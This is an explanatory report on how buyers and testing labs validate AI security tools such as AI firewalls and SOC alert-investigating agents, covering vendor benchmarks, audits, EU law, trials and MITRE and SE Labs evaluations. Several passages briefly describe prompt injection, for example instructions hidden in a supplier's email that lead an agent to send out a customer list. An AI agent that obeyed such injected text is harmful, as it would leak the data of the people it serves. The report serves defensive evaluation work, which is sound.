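# Independent Validation of AI Security Tools and the Role of Partnerships Between AI Developers and Security Vendors

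## What AI security tools are and what it means to validate them

AI security tools either protect AI systems from attack or use AI to do security work. The first group includes filters that screen the messages people send to a company's chatbot. The second includes software that reviews security alerts or looks for flaws in code in place of a human analyst. Validating a tool means checking whether it does what its seller claims. The validation is independent when the party doing the checking doesn't sell the product and the seller doesn't control the method, the test cases or the publication of results.

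A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service chatbot and a small security team that has fallen behind on its alerts. One security vendor offers it an AI firewall, which inspects the chatbot's inputs and outputs and blocks attacks. Another offers an AI agent that closes low-risk alerts by itself. Each vendor quotes a success rate, which could be like those real vendors publish. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, the sales page for its firewall, gives a score of 97.7% on a test named PINT and a false positive rate of 0.16%. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* page advertises "decision accuracy" above 98% for its alert agent.

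These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because PINT is Lakera's own test. For the first version, Lakera assembled 3,007 English inputs: known attacks from public collections, attacks from its private database, ordinary chat messages, long documents, and harmless texts that look like attacks. Lakera sensibly keeps the set private so that nobody can train on it, and it promises never to train its own product on it directly. But it also credits its firewall's abilities to proprietary databases that draw partly on a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot, and some of PINT's attacks come from the same game. The firewall could therefore do unusually well on PINT even if Lakera never trained it on any of the test inputs.

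CrowdStrike's figure has a similar problem. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own expert analysts. In its product announcement, CrowdStrike (2025) said it had trained the agent on millions of real triage decisions from years of the same team's work. The figure therefore measures how closely the agent matches the analysts whose decisions it was trained on. If the analysts dismiss a real intrusion as harmless and the agent does too, that counts as a correct decision.

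Neither company hides this, but a buyer who reads only the headline will probably take "98% accuracy" to mean that the agent catches 98% of attacks, which is a different measure.

### The products

An AI firewall sits between an AI application and the people or documents that supply its input. According to Lakera's *Prompt Defense* documentation, the application can use the firewall's verdicts to block a message, warn the user or flag the event for the security team. In prompt injection, the main threat, instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The product brief for Akamai's *Firewall for AI* lists other threats, including toxic output and leaks of sensitive data. NSS Labs, a testing lab (an organisation that tests security products and publishes or sells the results), calls such products "AI Protection Systems" and notes that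 they run outside the model, application or agent they guard.

Agent-protection products guard systems that can do more harm than a chatbot. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) defines an agentic system as one in which an AI model can plan, use tools, retrieve data or otherwise act on behalf of a user. AMTSO, a standards body whose members include security vendors as well as testing labs, approved the guidelines that September (AMTSO, 2026). A prompt injection may make a chatbot say something embarrassing, but one hidden in a supplier's email may make an agent send the customer list to a stranger. A product that guards agents can therefore check the tools an agent has available, the calls it makes to them and what it writes into its memory, as well as its messages.

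In practice, one product often does both jobs. Lakera's firewall, now called Check Point AI Guardrails, also screens the tool responses and web pages that agents read. The boundaries between product categories may also change. Jonathan Care, a KuppingerCole analyst interviewed in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), predicted that stand-alone prompt-injection detection will be absorbed into network gateways and the AI developers' own guardrails. A separate product that a buyer tests this year may therefore be part of a larger one when the buyer renews it next year.

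The retailer's second offer belongs in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches over an organisation's computers, networks and accounts, around the clock in larger organisations. Monitoring software raises an alert when something looks odd, such as a login from a new country. An analyst gathers the surrounding evidence, decides whether an attack is under way, and then closes the alert or passes it to someone who can isolate the machine or lock the account. Security agents that investigate alerts take over some or all of these steps. SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), a market study, reports that trackers count close to 140 vendors in this market, and treats more than 60 as dedicated platforms. Buyers can add such an agent to their existing tools, get it as an upgrade to the automation software that already runs their response routines, or take it as part of one vendor's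 platform.

The other large class of security agent finds vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, points out that a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but no comparable proof exists that code is safe. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. These tools look easier to grade because their tasks have binary outcomes, since a vulnerability either exists or it doesn't, according to CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). But when no exploit works, graders can't be sure which outcome is correct.

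### Detection, prevention and error

A product detects an attack when it identifies the event and records or reports it. It prevents the attack when it stops or seriously disrupts the harmful outcome. If the agent with the poisoned email sends off the customer list and the product raises an alarm a second later, the product has only detected the attack. If the product misses the email but blocks the outgoing message, AMTSO reasonably counts this as prevention because the customer list was not sent.

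A miss is an attack that the product neither detects nor prevents. A false positive is a harmless event, request or piece of code that the product flags as dangerous. What counts as a miss or a false positive depends on the product.

| Product | A miss | A false positive |
|---|---|---|
| AI firewall | An injected instruction reaches the chatbot | The firewall blocks a customer's ordinary question |
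| Agent-protection product | The agent carries out the attacker's instruction | The product halts an authorised task, such as an approved bulk export |
| Alert-investigating agent | The agent closes an alert about a real intrusion | The agent escalates a harmless alert |
| Vulnerability-finding tool | The tool passes exploitable code as safe | The tool reports safe code as exploitable |

A security tool can get a high detection rate by flagging everything, whatever model it uses. In September 2026 AWS released a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, in which about half the code samples contain a real vulnerability and the rest only look as if they do. With a plain prompt, the model Mistral Large missed none of the vulnerabilities, but it also flagged 99.0% of the safe code. Its overall accuracy was 52.2%, roughly what random guessing would score. Claude Haiku 4.5 also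 missed nothing, and flagged 92.1% of the safe code. These results are worse than ordinary code would produce, because AWS removed samples that models got right easily. They also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

It gets worse when attacks are rare, as they usually are. Let *a* be the share of messages that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then the share of flagged messages that really are attacks is

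*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives a million messages a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. Suppose also that Lakera's reported false positive rate is accurate and that the firewall catches 97.7% of attacks. The second assumption is generous, since PINT mixes attacks with harmless inputs and its score is not a detection rate. The firewall then stops 977 attacks, misses 23, and blocks 1,598 harmless messages. About 38% of the blocked messages are attacks, which might be acceptable. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would block 49,950 harmless messages, and only about 2% of blocked messages would be attacks. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share.

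So the retailer should care a great deal about where the 0.16% comes from, and Lakera doesn't say how many cases it is based on. One error in 625 harmless inputs and 1,600 errors in a million both give a rate of 0.16%, but the first result is much less reliable. The kind of harmless input matters too. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters on several AI platforms and found that they often mistook code review requests for attacks, so a software company would learn very little from a rate measured on shoppers' questions.

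A single accuracy figure for the alert agent doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. CrowdStrike said in its launch announcement that the agent saves more than 40 hours of work a week on average, which it calculated by counting five minutes for each alert handled. That implies about 480 alerts a week. At 98% agreement, the agent and the analysts would differ on up to ten of them, which could be harmless alerts that the agent escalated or intrusions that it closed. If only five of the 480 alerts were real intrusions, an agent that closed every alert would be right 99% of the time.

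### Who does the checking

Vendors routinely test their own products, and they should, because they know the products best and can test every new version. But they also choose which results to publish.

Buyers can test a tool themselves, and Lakera's documentation advises customers to measure true and false positive rates on data representative of their own application. This works especially well for false positives, because buyers know their own ordinary traffic best. Testing whether the tool catches attacks is harder, because few buyers have a collection of attacks to use. Lakera's guide points them to public datasets, which a vendor may already have used to build its product. The guide also has customers choose their settings together with Lakera's experts, so the test isn't entirely the buyer's own.

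*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) argues that independent evaluation matters more now because AI agents lower the skill an attack requires and shorten the time defenders have to respond. Third parties can test whether products work in realistic customer environments, whether fixes hold and how fast defences contain an attack. Liles writes for Cisco, which sells products that these tests would rank.

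But a third party isn't automatically independent. Independence has at least four parts, and a test can have some of them without the others.

Money is the most obvious source of pressure on a tester. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*, from the testing lab SecureIQLab, describes its test of AI firewalls as "non-commissioned", meaning that no vendor ordered it. That rules out pressure from a vendor commissioning the test, but it doesn't establish who does pay or whether the vendors under test buy anything else from the lab.

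Whoever picks the test cases has at least as much influence, because a vendor that knows its product's weak spots can leave them out. The announcement of SecureIQLab's *The first independent AI firewall validation* says that "no vendor designed the criteria" and lists 24 attack scenarios and eight false-positive scenarios. By contrast, a vendor designed PINT.

A tester needs access to the product and sometimes also to the model inside it, which an AI developer may offer only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. It usually helps for testers to keep parts of the test secret. AWS withholds the answers to its benchmark and mixes 5,127 unscored samples in with the 9,695 scored ones, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test.

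The last part is the power to stop publication, which a vendor can have to some degree without a veto in a contract. SACR says that no vendor relationship influenced its rankings, and there is no reason to doubt it. But much of its evidence came from vendors' briefings and live demonstrations, and it ranked only the 18 vendors for which it had enough material. A vendor that expected a bad ranking could therefore avoid one by showing little.

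### A model is not a product

An AI security product consists of a model, the software around it, the permissions it holds and the settings its customer has chosen. Many published results cover only the model, so even a fully independent result may not show how well the whole product works.

AWS's results show how much the parts of a tool outside the model can matter. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 81.0% of safe code and missed 1.5% of vulnerabilities. With a prompt that required proof of an exploit, the same model wrongly flagged 10.1% of safe code and missed 33.6% of vulnerabilities. A finished product changes far more than the prompt. It may run the code, look up the network's configuration or have a second model check the first. AWS did not test such systems. It argues that extra passes can't supply knowledge the model lacks, which seems right for a model that only repeats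 its own judgement but much less clear for one that can gather new evidence.

Permissions and settings differ between customers. CrowdStrike's agent takes no automated response actions by default, and each customer decides which actions it may perform and which need human approval. Customers who build their own agents on CrowdStrike's platform also choose the model. Two companies can therefore buy the same product and run rather different systems. A product can also change over time. CrowdStrike advertised "over 98%" in February 2025 and still does in late 2026, with the same footnote, but it does not name the model or the date of the measurement in either place.

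The model can also make the product that guards it look more effective than it is. If the retailer's chatbot declines a malicious request by itself (a model refusal), the attack fails, and a careless tester will credit the firewall. AMTSO wants testers to record refusals separately for this reason. It also warns that results may not carry over from one model, or one release of a model, to another. If the retailer later moved its chatbot to a cheaper model that refused less often, attacks that the firewall had been missing would start to succeed.

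## What buyers check before purchase: certificates, questionnaires and trials

Before trying either tool, the retailer will probably ask both vendors for paperwork, which vendors keep ready. These documents are worth reading, but most describe how the vendor runs its business, so a vendor could hold every certificate in the table below and still sell a firewall that misses half of all attacks.

| Scheme | Who assesses | What they examine | How long it lasts | Attacks on the product |
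|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type II | An independent accounting firm | Whether the vendor's controls worked over a period | No expiry date, but buyers usually want a report from the past year | None by the auditor |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages information security | Three years, with yearly check-ups | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages its AI systems | Three years, with yearly check-ups | None |
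| FedRAMP (traditional route) | An accredited assessor, after which a US federal agency decides | The security controls of a cloud service | As long as monitoring and yearly assessments continue | Yes, attempts to break into the service |
| Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory, after which a national authority certifies | The security functions that the vendor lists for one version | Usually five years | Yes, in more depth at higher levels |
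| AI Controls Matrix | The vendor itself or an outside assessor | Controls in 18 areas, from auditing to device management | Assessment at least once a year | "Where applicable" |

Vendors generally hire and pay their own assessors under these schemes, and have a large say in what the assessment covers. Accreditation and professional rules limit how far an assessor can favor a client, but they don't change what is assessed.

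### Audits and certificates

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a vendor's controls, which are procedures such as removing a departing employee's access. Security is always in scope, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months according to Infosec Conferences, an events site. The site also notes that the result is a report, not a certificate.

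Processing integrity comes closest to covering whether the product works, because it concerns complete and accurate processing. But the auditor checks the vendor's controls against the vendor's own commitments, so the audit doesn't cover a detection rate unless the vendor has promised one.

The retailer should also check that the report covers the tool it wants to buy. Under the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), an examination can cover a whole company or only a subsidiary or division. This check matters most when one vendor has recently bought another, as Check Point did with Lakera.

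If a vendor hires penetration testers to try to break into its systems, its SOC 2 report may list the testing as a control. The auditor checks that the testing took place but doesn't attack the systems. The accounting firm EY warns that a line such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer be enough, now that AI has sped up attacks.

Some SOC 2 reports are also poor. The AICPA's vice president for ethics, Carl Mayes, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms rely too heavily on third-party software platforms that help produce the reports. The worry is that firms use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures for quite different clients, which breaks professional standards. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Where they see warning signs, they may now pull several SOC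 2 files, often about five, and compare them, because a copied audit can look normal on its own. A buyer sees only one vendor's report, so can rarely make that comparison.

The SOC 2 criteria are about to change. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the deadline for comments on a new draft. In *The future of SOC reporting*, the accounting firm KPMG expects the update to cover AI and auditors to examine matters such as model reliability and explainability. That would help a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor monitors its models, though it would still be an audit of the vendor's controls.

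ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is its counterpart for AI. Auditors from a certification body read the vendor's policies, interview staff and look for evidence that the vendor identifies its risks, assigns someone to each and follows up. For an AI firewall, a 42001 auditor might ask who approves a new version and how the vendor assesses the harm from a mistake. Neither standard sets a minimum detection rate, so a vendor with a mediocre firewall could earn both certificates if it keeps excellent records of the firewall's weaknesses.

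FedRAMP and Common Criteria do involve attacks. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Its traditional route includes penetration tests, in which testers try, among other things, to get from one customer's account into another's. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence. The retailer isn't a federal agency, but a vendor's authorisation can reasonably reassure it, since an alert agent will read its logs and a leak would be serious. However, the testers are trying to break into the service and have no reason to measure whether the agent recognises a break-in at the retailer.

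Common Criteria could in principle go further. The vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security functions, and a laboratory checks that the product performs them and looks for ways to bypass them. If a vendor listed blocking prompt injections as a function, the laboratory would have to test it. But the result would be a pass or a fail, with no detection rate or false positive rate. The certificate also covers only one version in one configuration, which suits a network appliance better than a cloud service whose vendor may replace the model a month later.

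### Questionnaires and newer AI schemes

Many buyers also send vendors a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a common list of things to ask about, the AI Controls Matrix (version 1.1, June 2026), and a matching questionnaire that vendors can fill in themselves. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise buyers to get the provider's audit report or certification and look for gaps that matter for their own use. If the retailer did this with a typical SOC 2 report, the biggest gap would be the lack of any evidence on detection.

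The matrix covers AI in more detail than the older schemes do. Independent assessments should happen at least yearly, and a new model can trigger an extra one, so a vendor that follows the guidance shouldn't show buyers an assessment of a model it has since replaced. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), written for sellers, suggest red-teaming (staged attacks) to confirm that a fix works, and tracking reductions in false positives and false negatives.

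These are good suggestions, but they leave the vendor a lot of discretion. The guidance requires adversarial testing only "where applicable" and sets no limit on acceptable errors. It recommends assessors who are independent of the teams that build and run the system, but a vendor's internal audit department could arguably meet that condition.

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a certification for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. That standard includes adversarial testing by outsiders, which is useful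 for a security agent because it reads text that attackers write. But an agent can resist every attempt to manipulate it and still close an alert about a real intrusion because it misread the evidence.

None of these schemes certifies that an AI security tool catches a known share of attacks with a known rate of false positives. To measure both, the retailer needs a product test, which vendors often pay for, or a trial of its own.

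### What EU law requires

EU law doesn't fill the gap either. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so the high-risk rules normally don't cover an ordinary AI firewall or alert agent. They might cover a tool that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats, because the Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk.

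The EU AI Act will require sellers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as monitoring workers, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already test them adversarially, but that duty covers the model inside a security tool, not the tool itself.

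The Cyber Resilience Act probably matters more to security vendors. It covers software and hardware sold in the EU, and since September 11, 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027 they must also ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and test their security regularly. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems need an outside assessment. Whether an AI firewall counts as a firewall depends on its core function, and a tool that runs purely as a cloud service may fall outside the Act. The Act is about whether attackers can break the product, so a firewall with no exploitable flaws could comply even if its detection rate were very poor.

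### Running a trial

Craig Lawson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warns in Computer Weekly's *How AI agents are driving the future of security operations* that vendors of alert-investigating agents often overpromise. Lawson recommends that buyers run a proof of concept in their own environment and judge it by the time taken to respond to and contain attacks and by reductions in false positives or analyst workload. Running a trial is sound advice, but none of these measures directly counts missed intrusions, so an agent that closed every alert could still do well on some of them.

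The retailer should therefore decide before the trial how many misses it will tolerate, and then start with past alerts. It gives the agent several hundred that analysts have already closed, including every one that turned out to be a real incident, and compares the agent's verdicts with theirs. This is quick, but it can easily make the agent look better than it is. If the agent can read the ticketing system, it may find the analyst's closing note, and a web address that nobody recognised in March may be on public blocklists by November. The test can also make the agent look worse, because some logs the analyst used may have expired, leaving the agent with less evidence.

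The retailer next tests the agent on live alerts. The agent has permission to read the retailer's data but not to close alerts, lock accounts or isolate machines. Analysts work as usual and don't see its verdicts until they have recorded their own. A senior analyst then examines every disagreement, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the agent. The senior analyst also checks a sample of the agreements, because the agent and the analysts may make the same mistakes, which is the weakness in CrowdStrike's accuracy figure.

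Some alerts have no human verdict to compare with the agent's. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), based on a survey for Prophet Security, a vendor of these agents, found that the average organisation leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. An agent could help most with these alerts, but a trial that copies the analysts' normal queue leaves them out. Teams also switch off detection rules when they can't keep up with the results. *Gartner* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article that Prophet sponsored and one of its product managers wrote, sensibly suggests adding some suppressed alerts back for the trial. This adds work because somebody has to investigate them properly to find out whether the agent was right.

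A trial of the AI firewall is simpler. The retailer lets it score real messages without blocking any, and staff read the ones it would have blocked. That gives a good estimate of false positives within days.

### What a trial misses

Real intrusions are rare, so a short trial says little about misses. Suppose the retailer runs the agent for a month, two real intrusions occur and the agent catches both. If *m* is the share of intrusions that an agent misses and *k* is the number that occur during the trial, the chance that it catches them all is

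(1 − *m*)^*k*

At two intrusions a month, an agent that misses half of all intrusions would still have a 25% chance of catching both in a given month. To be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 5%, the retailer would have to see it catch 59 in a row, assuming the outcomes are independent. That would take about two and a half years, and the vendor would probably have changed the model several times by then.

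The firewall has a similar problem. In the earlier example, it missed 23 attacks among the more than 997,000 messages it let through, so staff would have to read about 43,000 messages, on average, to find each missed attack.

The retailer can remedy this with staged attacks. It can hire testers to break into a few of its machines and plant injected instructions in log entries, supplier emails and chat messages, which gives it as many known attacks as it can afford. The testers will use attacks they already know how to carry out, and the vendor may have trained its product on the same techniques, but a good score is still much better evidence than a month without incident.

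If the agent can't act during the trial, the retailer also can't see the effects of its actions. The retailer can record that the agent would have isolated a payment server on a Saturday afternoon, but not how many tills would have stopped working. It also can't see how its analysts will behave once they read the agent's verdict first, when a tired analyst may just agree with it.

### What buyers do in practice

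Most teams that use these agents still check their work. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% have a human review every AI verdict before closing the alert. The research firm ViB questioned 250 security leaders and practitioners, 40% of whom run AI in their security operations centre, so the figure appears to rest on about 100 people. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be roughly ten points either way. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* notes that Prophet commissioned the survey and that the answers are self-reported.

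Among respondents, who could evidently pick several methods, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, 32% use labelled datasets or staged attacks, and 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. Only 30% said that the AI agrees with an experienced analyst at least 90% of the time, and 22% put agreement between 50% and 69%. These estimates cover many different products, so they don't refute CrowdStrike's 98% figure, but they suggest that buyers shouldn't expect such a number by default.

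An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance rightly argues that waiting for human confirmation delays the response and can recreate the backlog that the AI was meant to clear. A buyer who plans to review every verdict should also include the reviewers' hours in the cost of the tool. Without full review, though, most buyers would be trusting an agent whose miss rate they don't know, because few have measured it.

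The best figures on this come from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey by the security training company SANS Institute of 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. The most commonly tracked measure is time and cost savings, at 45%. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats the AI caught, and 17% formally track the false positive rate. To validate their tools, 41% run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which is close to the trial described above. Roughly two-thirds said AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Bromiley works at the security vendor Prophet, and another vendor, Backslash, sponsored the survey, though it's hard to see how either would gain from some of these answers.

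In the same survey, 69% of organisations run AI-specific assessments of third parties, but 47% trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. Bromiley concludes that the assessments must be form-filling exercises, which goes a little too far, since a company might audit its riskier suppliers and trust the rest. But a buyer who doesn't check a vendor's questionnaire answers has only the vendor's own account.

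Survey results differ on how far buyers let the tools act alone. In Kohgadai's survey, 44% let the AI recommend actions for a human to carry out, 30% let it take low-risk actions itself, 13% extend that to medium-risk actions, and 13% allow no actions at all. Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), based on 450 security leaders, found that 72% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity or below. Torq sells security automation, and its question about comfort was easier to agree to than Kohgadai's about what teams actually permit. Incident severity also differs from the risk of an action, since a minor incident can call for a drastic action.

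Adoption figures vary for similar reasons. In a separate survey of 444 respondents, the SANS Institute (2026) found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Gurucul, another vendor, surveyed more than 700 security leaders and put adoption at 87%, as reported in BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools*, but that figure includes organisations that were only piloting or evaluating the tools. Kohgadai's figure would be 96% on the same loose definition.

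SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for rating security operations centres, surveyed about 200 of them on the value they get from AI. According to CyberSensus, 10% reported excellent value, 19% good value, and the other 71% some value or none. These figures are opinions, although CyberSensus calls them an objective benchmark. Combining "some" with "none" may also make the result look worse than it is.

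### The Gartner forecast

Vendors also often quote a forecast that 70% of security operations centres will pilot AI agents and only 15% will see results. The forecast is for 2028 and comes from *Validate the Promises of AI SOC Agents With These Key Questions*, an October 2025 Gartner report by Lawson and Andrew Davies. The 70% refers to large centres, and Help Net Security quotes the rest of the forecast as "only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation".

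Without its last three words, the sentence changes from a warning to buyers who skip a proper trial into a prediction that most of these products will fail. Those words are missing from the headline of the same article and from the top of Prophet Security's *Most AI SOC Agents Won't Deliver on Their Promises*, a page where readers can download the report. Even the full sentence is ambiguous, because the 15% could be a share of all large centres, of those that run pilots, or of those that run pilots without a structured evaluation. Lawson repeats the forecast in Computer Weekly but gives no data or method for either number. A buyer can reasonably treat it as an experienced analyst's opinion that trials matter, but shouldn't use the 15% to estimate its own chances.

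### Admission to a restricted programme

AI developers offer their strongest models for security work only to applicants they have vetted, and a buyer that is admitted may take this as a sign that it is ready to use them. In the opinion article *The waitlist is not the control* (2026), Nik Kale, a principal engineer at Cisco, argues that a vendor's decision to admit a company doesn't make that company ready to use the tool, and that the business needs its own guardrails.

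The argument is strongest for tools that find vulnerabilities. Suppose an AI developer gives the retailer access, and the model finds 300 flaws in the retailer's website in a week. If the retailer has two engineers to fix them, it has to keep a long list of ways to break into its website secret for months. The developer may have checked the retailer's identity and purpose, but it probably didn't check how fast the retailer can fix software, who can read the model's findings, or whether anyone can switch the tool off at night.

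The programmes' vetting is a useful first filter. An AI developer can turn away applicants with no plausible defensive purpose and cut off those who misuse the model, which no individual buyer could do for everyone else. But Kale's point still holds, because keeping attackers away from a model does not prepare a defender to use it. The retailer would still have to run its own trial and hire more engineers.

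## How testing labs evaluate security products, and who pays

The retailer's own trial would cover one or two products. Comparing ten products against the same attack requires a testing lab, and labs were comparing ordinary security software this way long before anyone sold AI agents. Many of their tests now cover endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which run on laptops and servers, record what programs do, and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. An alert-investigating agent spends much of its time reading alerts from such products. Tests of AI tools, such as those by SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, inherit many of the older tests' methods and incentives, so a buyer should know how the older tests can mislead.

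### The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques real attackers use. Since 2019 it has also used ATT&CK to test security products. As Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's analysts pick known attackers and reconstruct their methods from threat reports and malware samples. Other staff build a mock company network and write the tools to break into it as those attackers would. Detection engineers then work out what a good product should notice at each step. MITRE runs the attack against each product and publishes the results.

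Vendors volunteer for MITRE's tests and know beforehand which attackers MITRE will imitate. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test" and adds that vendors can adjust their products while it runs. The results are still useful because they show what a product can detect when its makers have prepared it for a particular attacker. But the retailer's copy would run on ordinary settings against attackers not known in advance, and it would probably do worse.

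### Scores of 100%

MITRE (2025) says it doesn't rank vendors, so the vendors rank themselves. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. Techzine explains that CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted attack steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. A log entry helps an analyst who already suspects an attack, but the retailer's analysts can't keep up with their alerts, so they probably wouldn't read it.

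A detection score also leaves out how many alerts the product raised and whether it blocked harmless actions. CrowdStrike and Sophos both scored 100% detection in the 2025 round. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike had generated a handful of detections in each scenario and Sophos hundreds, although Sophos's console may hide many of the less serious ones. MITRE also ran a test in which every action was harmless, and Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet each blocked at least one.

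The 2024 round was worse. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates, according to MITRE's summary of the interview. Techzine reports that some vendors set up their products to raise alerts on all kinds of background noise, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. It also cites Forrester's view that that year's high scores were unreliable.

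In 2025 MITRE gave more weight to precise alerts, and the average detection score was close to 100%, up from 73% in 2023. Techzine takes this as a sign that the test no longer separates good products from bad ones. That may be right, but part of the rise came from weaker participants not returning after 2024, when about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps.

MITRE also dropped one of its seven protection tests in 2025. In that test, an attacker tampered with a login system's trust settings, which proved too hard to distinguish from an administrator's ordinary work. Anyone who tests a security agent will face the same problem, because a test needs a correct answer for each event, and for some events even the people who staged the attack can't give a clear one.

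### Why vendors left

By Techzine's count, 30 vendors took part in MITRE's evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round that June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks both withdrew on the same day in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes all three companies saying, in similar terms, that they wanted to put their resources into product development. Microsoft had used its evaluation result to advertise its product as recently as December 2024.

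Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the test takes up a lot of vendors' time, that MITRE may have made it too hard that year, and that MITRE had let its annual forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which still took part that year, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity and not on better security.

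These explanations fit together. If preparing for a test takes months of engineers' time, and competitors will advertise 100% regardless, a vendor has little to gain from entering and something to lose. But a shortage of engineers can't fully explain the absence of Palo Alto Networks, which has since joined a rival test. A vendor's absence isn't good evidence that its product is weak or that it would have done well.

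The status of the 2026 round is unclear. MITRE set up an advisory council in February and promised to revive the vendor forum. In May, Field Effect (2026), which sells a managed detection service, announced that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations, but it didn't say whether it meant the enterprise round or another MITRE evaluation. No enterprise results for 2026 appear to be out yet, though this may just be a matter of timing, since the 2025 results came out on December 10. Field Effect's announcement also shows that vendors still claim 100% detection. The company reports "actionable detections across 100% of attack steps" in its 2024 evaluation, with an average detection time of 11 minutes, but doesn't give the number of alerts or the false positive rate.

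### SE Labs' PIVOT programme

SE Labs, a British testing lab, publicly launched a competing test named PIVOT in September 2026. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. All five have taken part in MITRE's evaluations. SE Labs' hackers began attacking the products in July, imitating state-backed groups and ransomware gangs. They planned to finish in October, and SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

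SE Labs sets the rules for its test, and they fix several weaknesses in MITRE's. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, it keeps secret which groups it is imitating until testing ends. It tells vendors the overall start and end dates but not when the attacks will come, and it wants products set up as a typical customer would have them, as SE Labs said when it announced the pilot. During the pilot, it didn't let vendors re-tune their products beyond the standard updates all customers get. It also checks for false positives. It records how far each attacker got, so a product that spots an intruder but lets the intruder reach the next machine gets a different result from one that stops the intrusion.

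Vendors still have some influence over whether and how their products are tested. Entry was at first by invitation, and a vendor can decline. The companies in the pilot also gave feedback, which SE Labs described as "already shaping" the full test. Such feedback is probably unavoidable, because vendors know best when a tester has set up their product wrongly.

The pilot's results stayed private, but SE Labs promises in *Inside the PIVOT Pilot* to publish the full test's results "even if they are uncomfortable for individual vendors". Cisco and Trend Micro were in the pilot but aren't among the participants announced for the full test. They may still have joined, since SE Labs doesn't present its list as complete. But a vendor that did badly in a private pilot would have a strong reason to skip the public test, and readers couldn't tell that this had happened.

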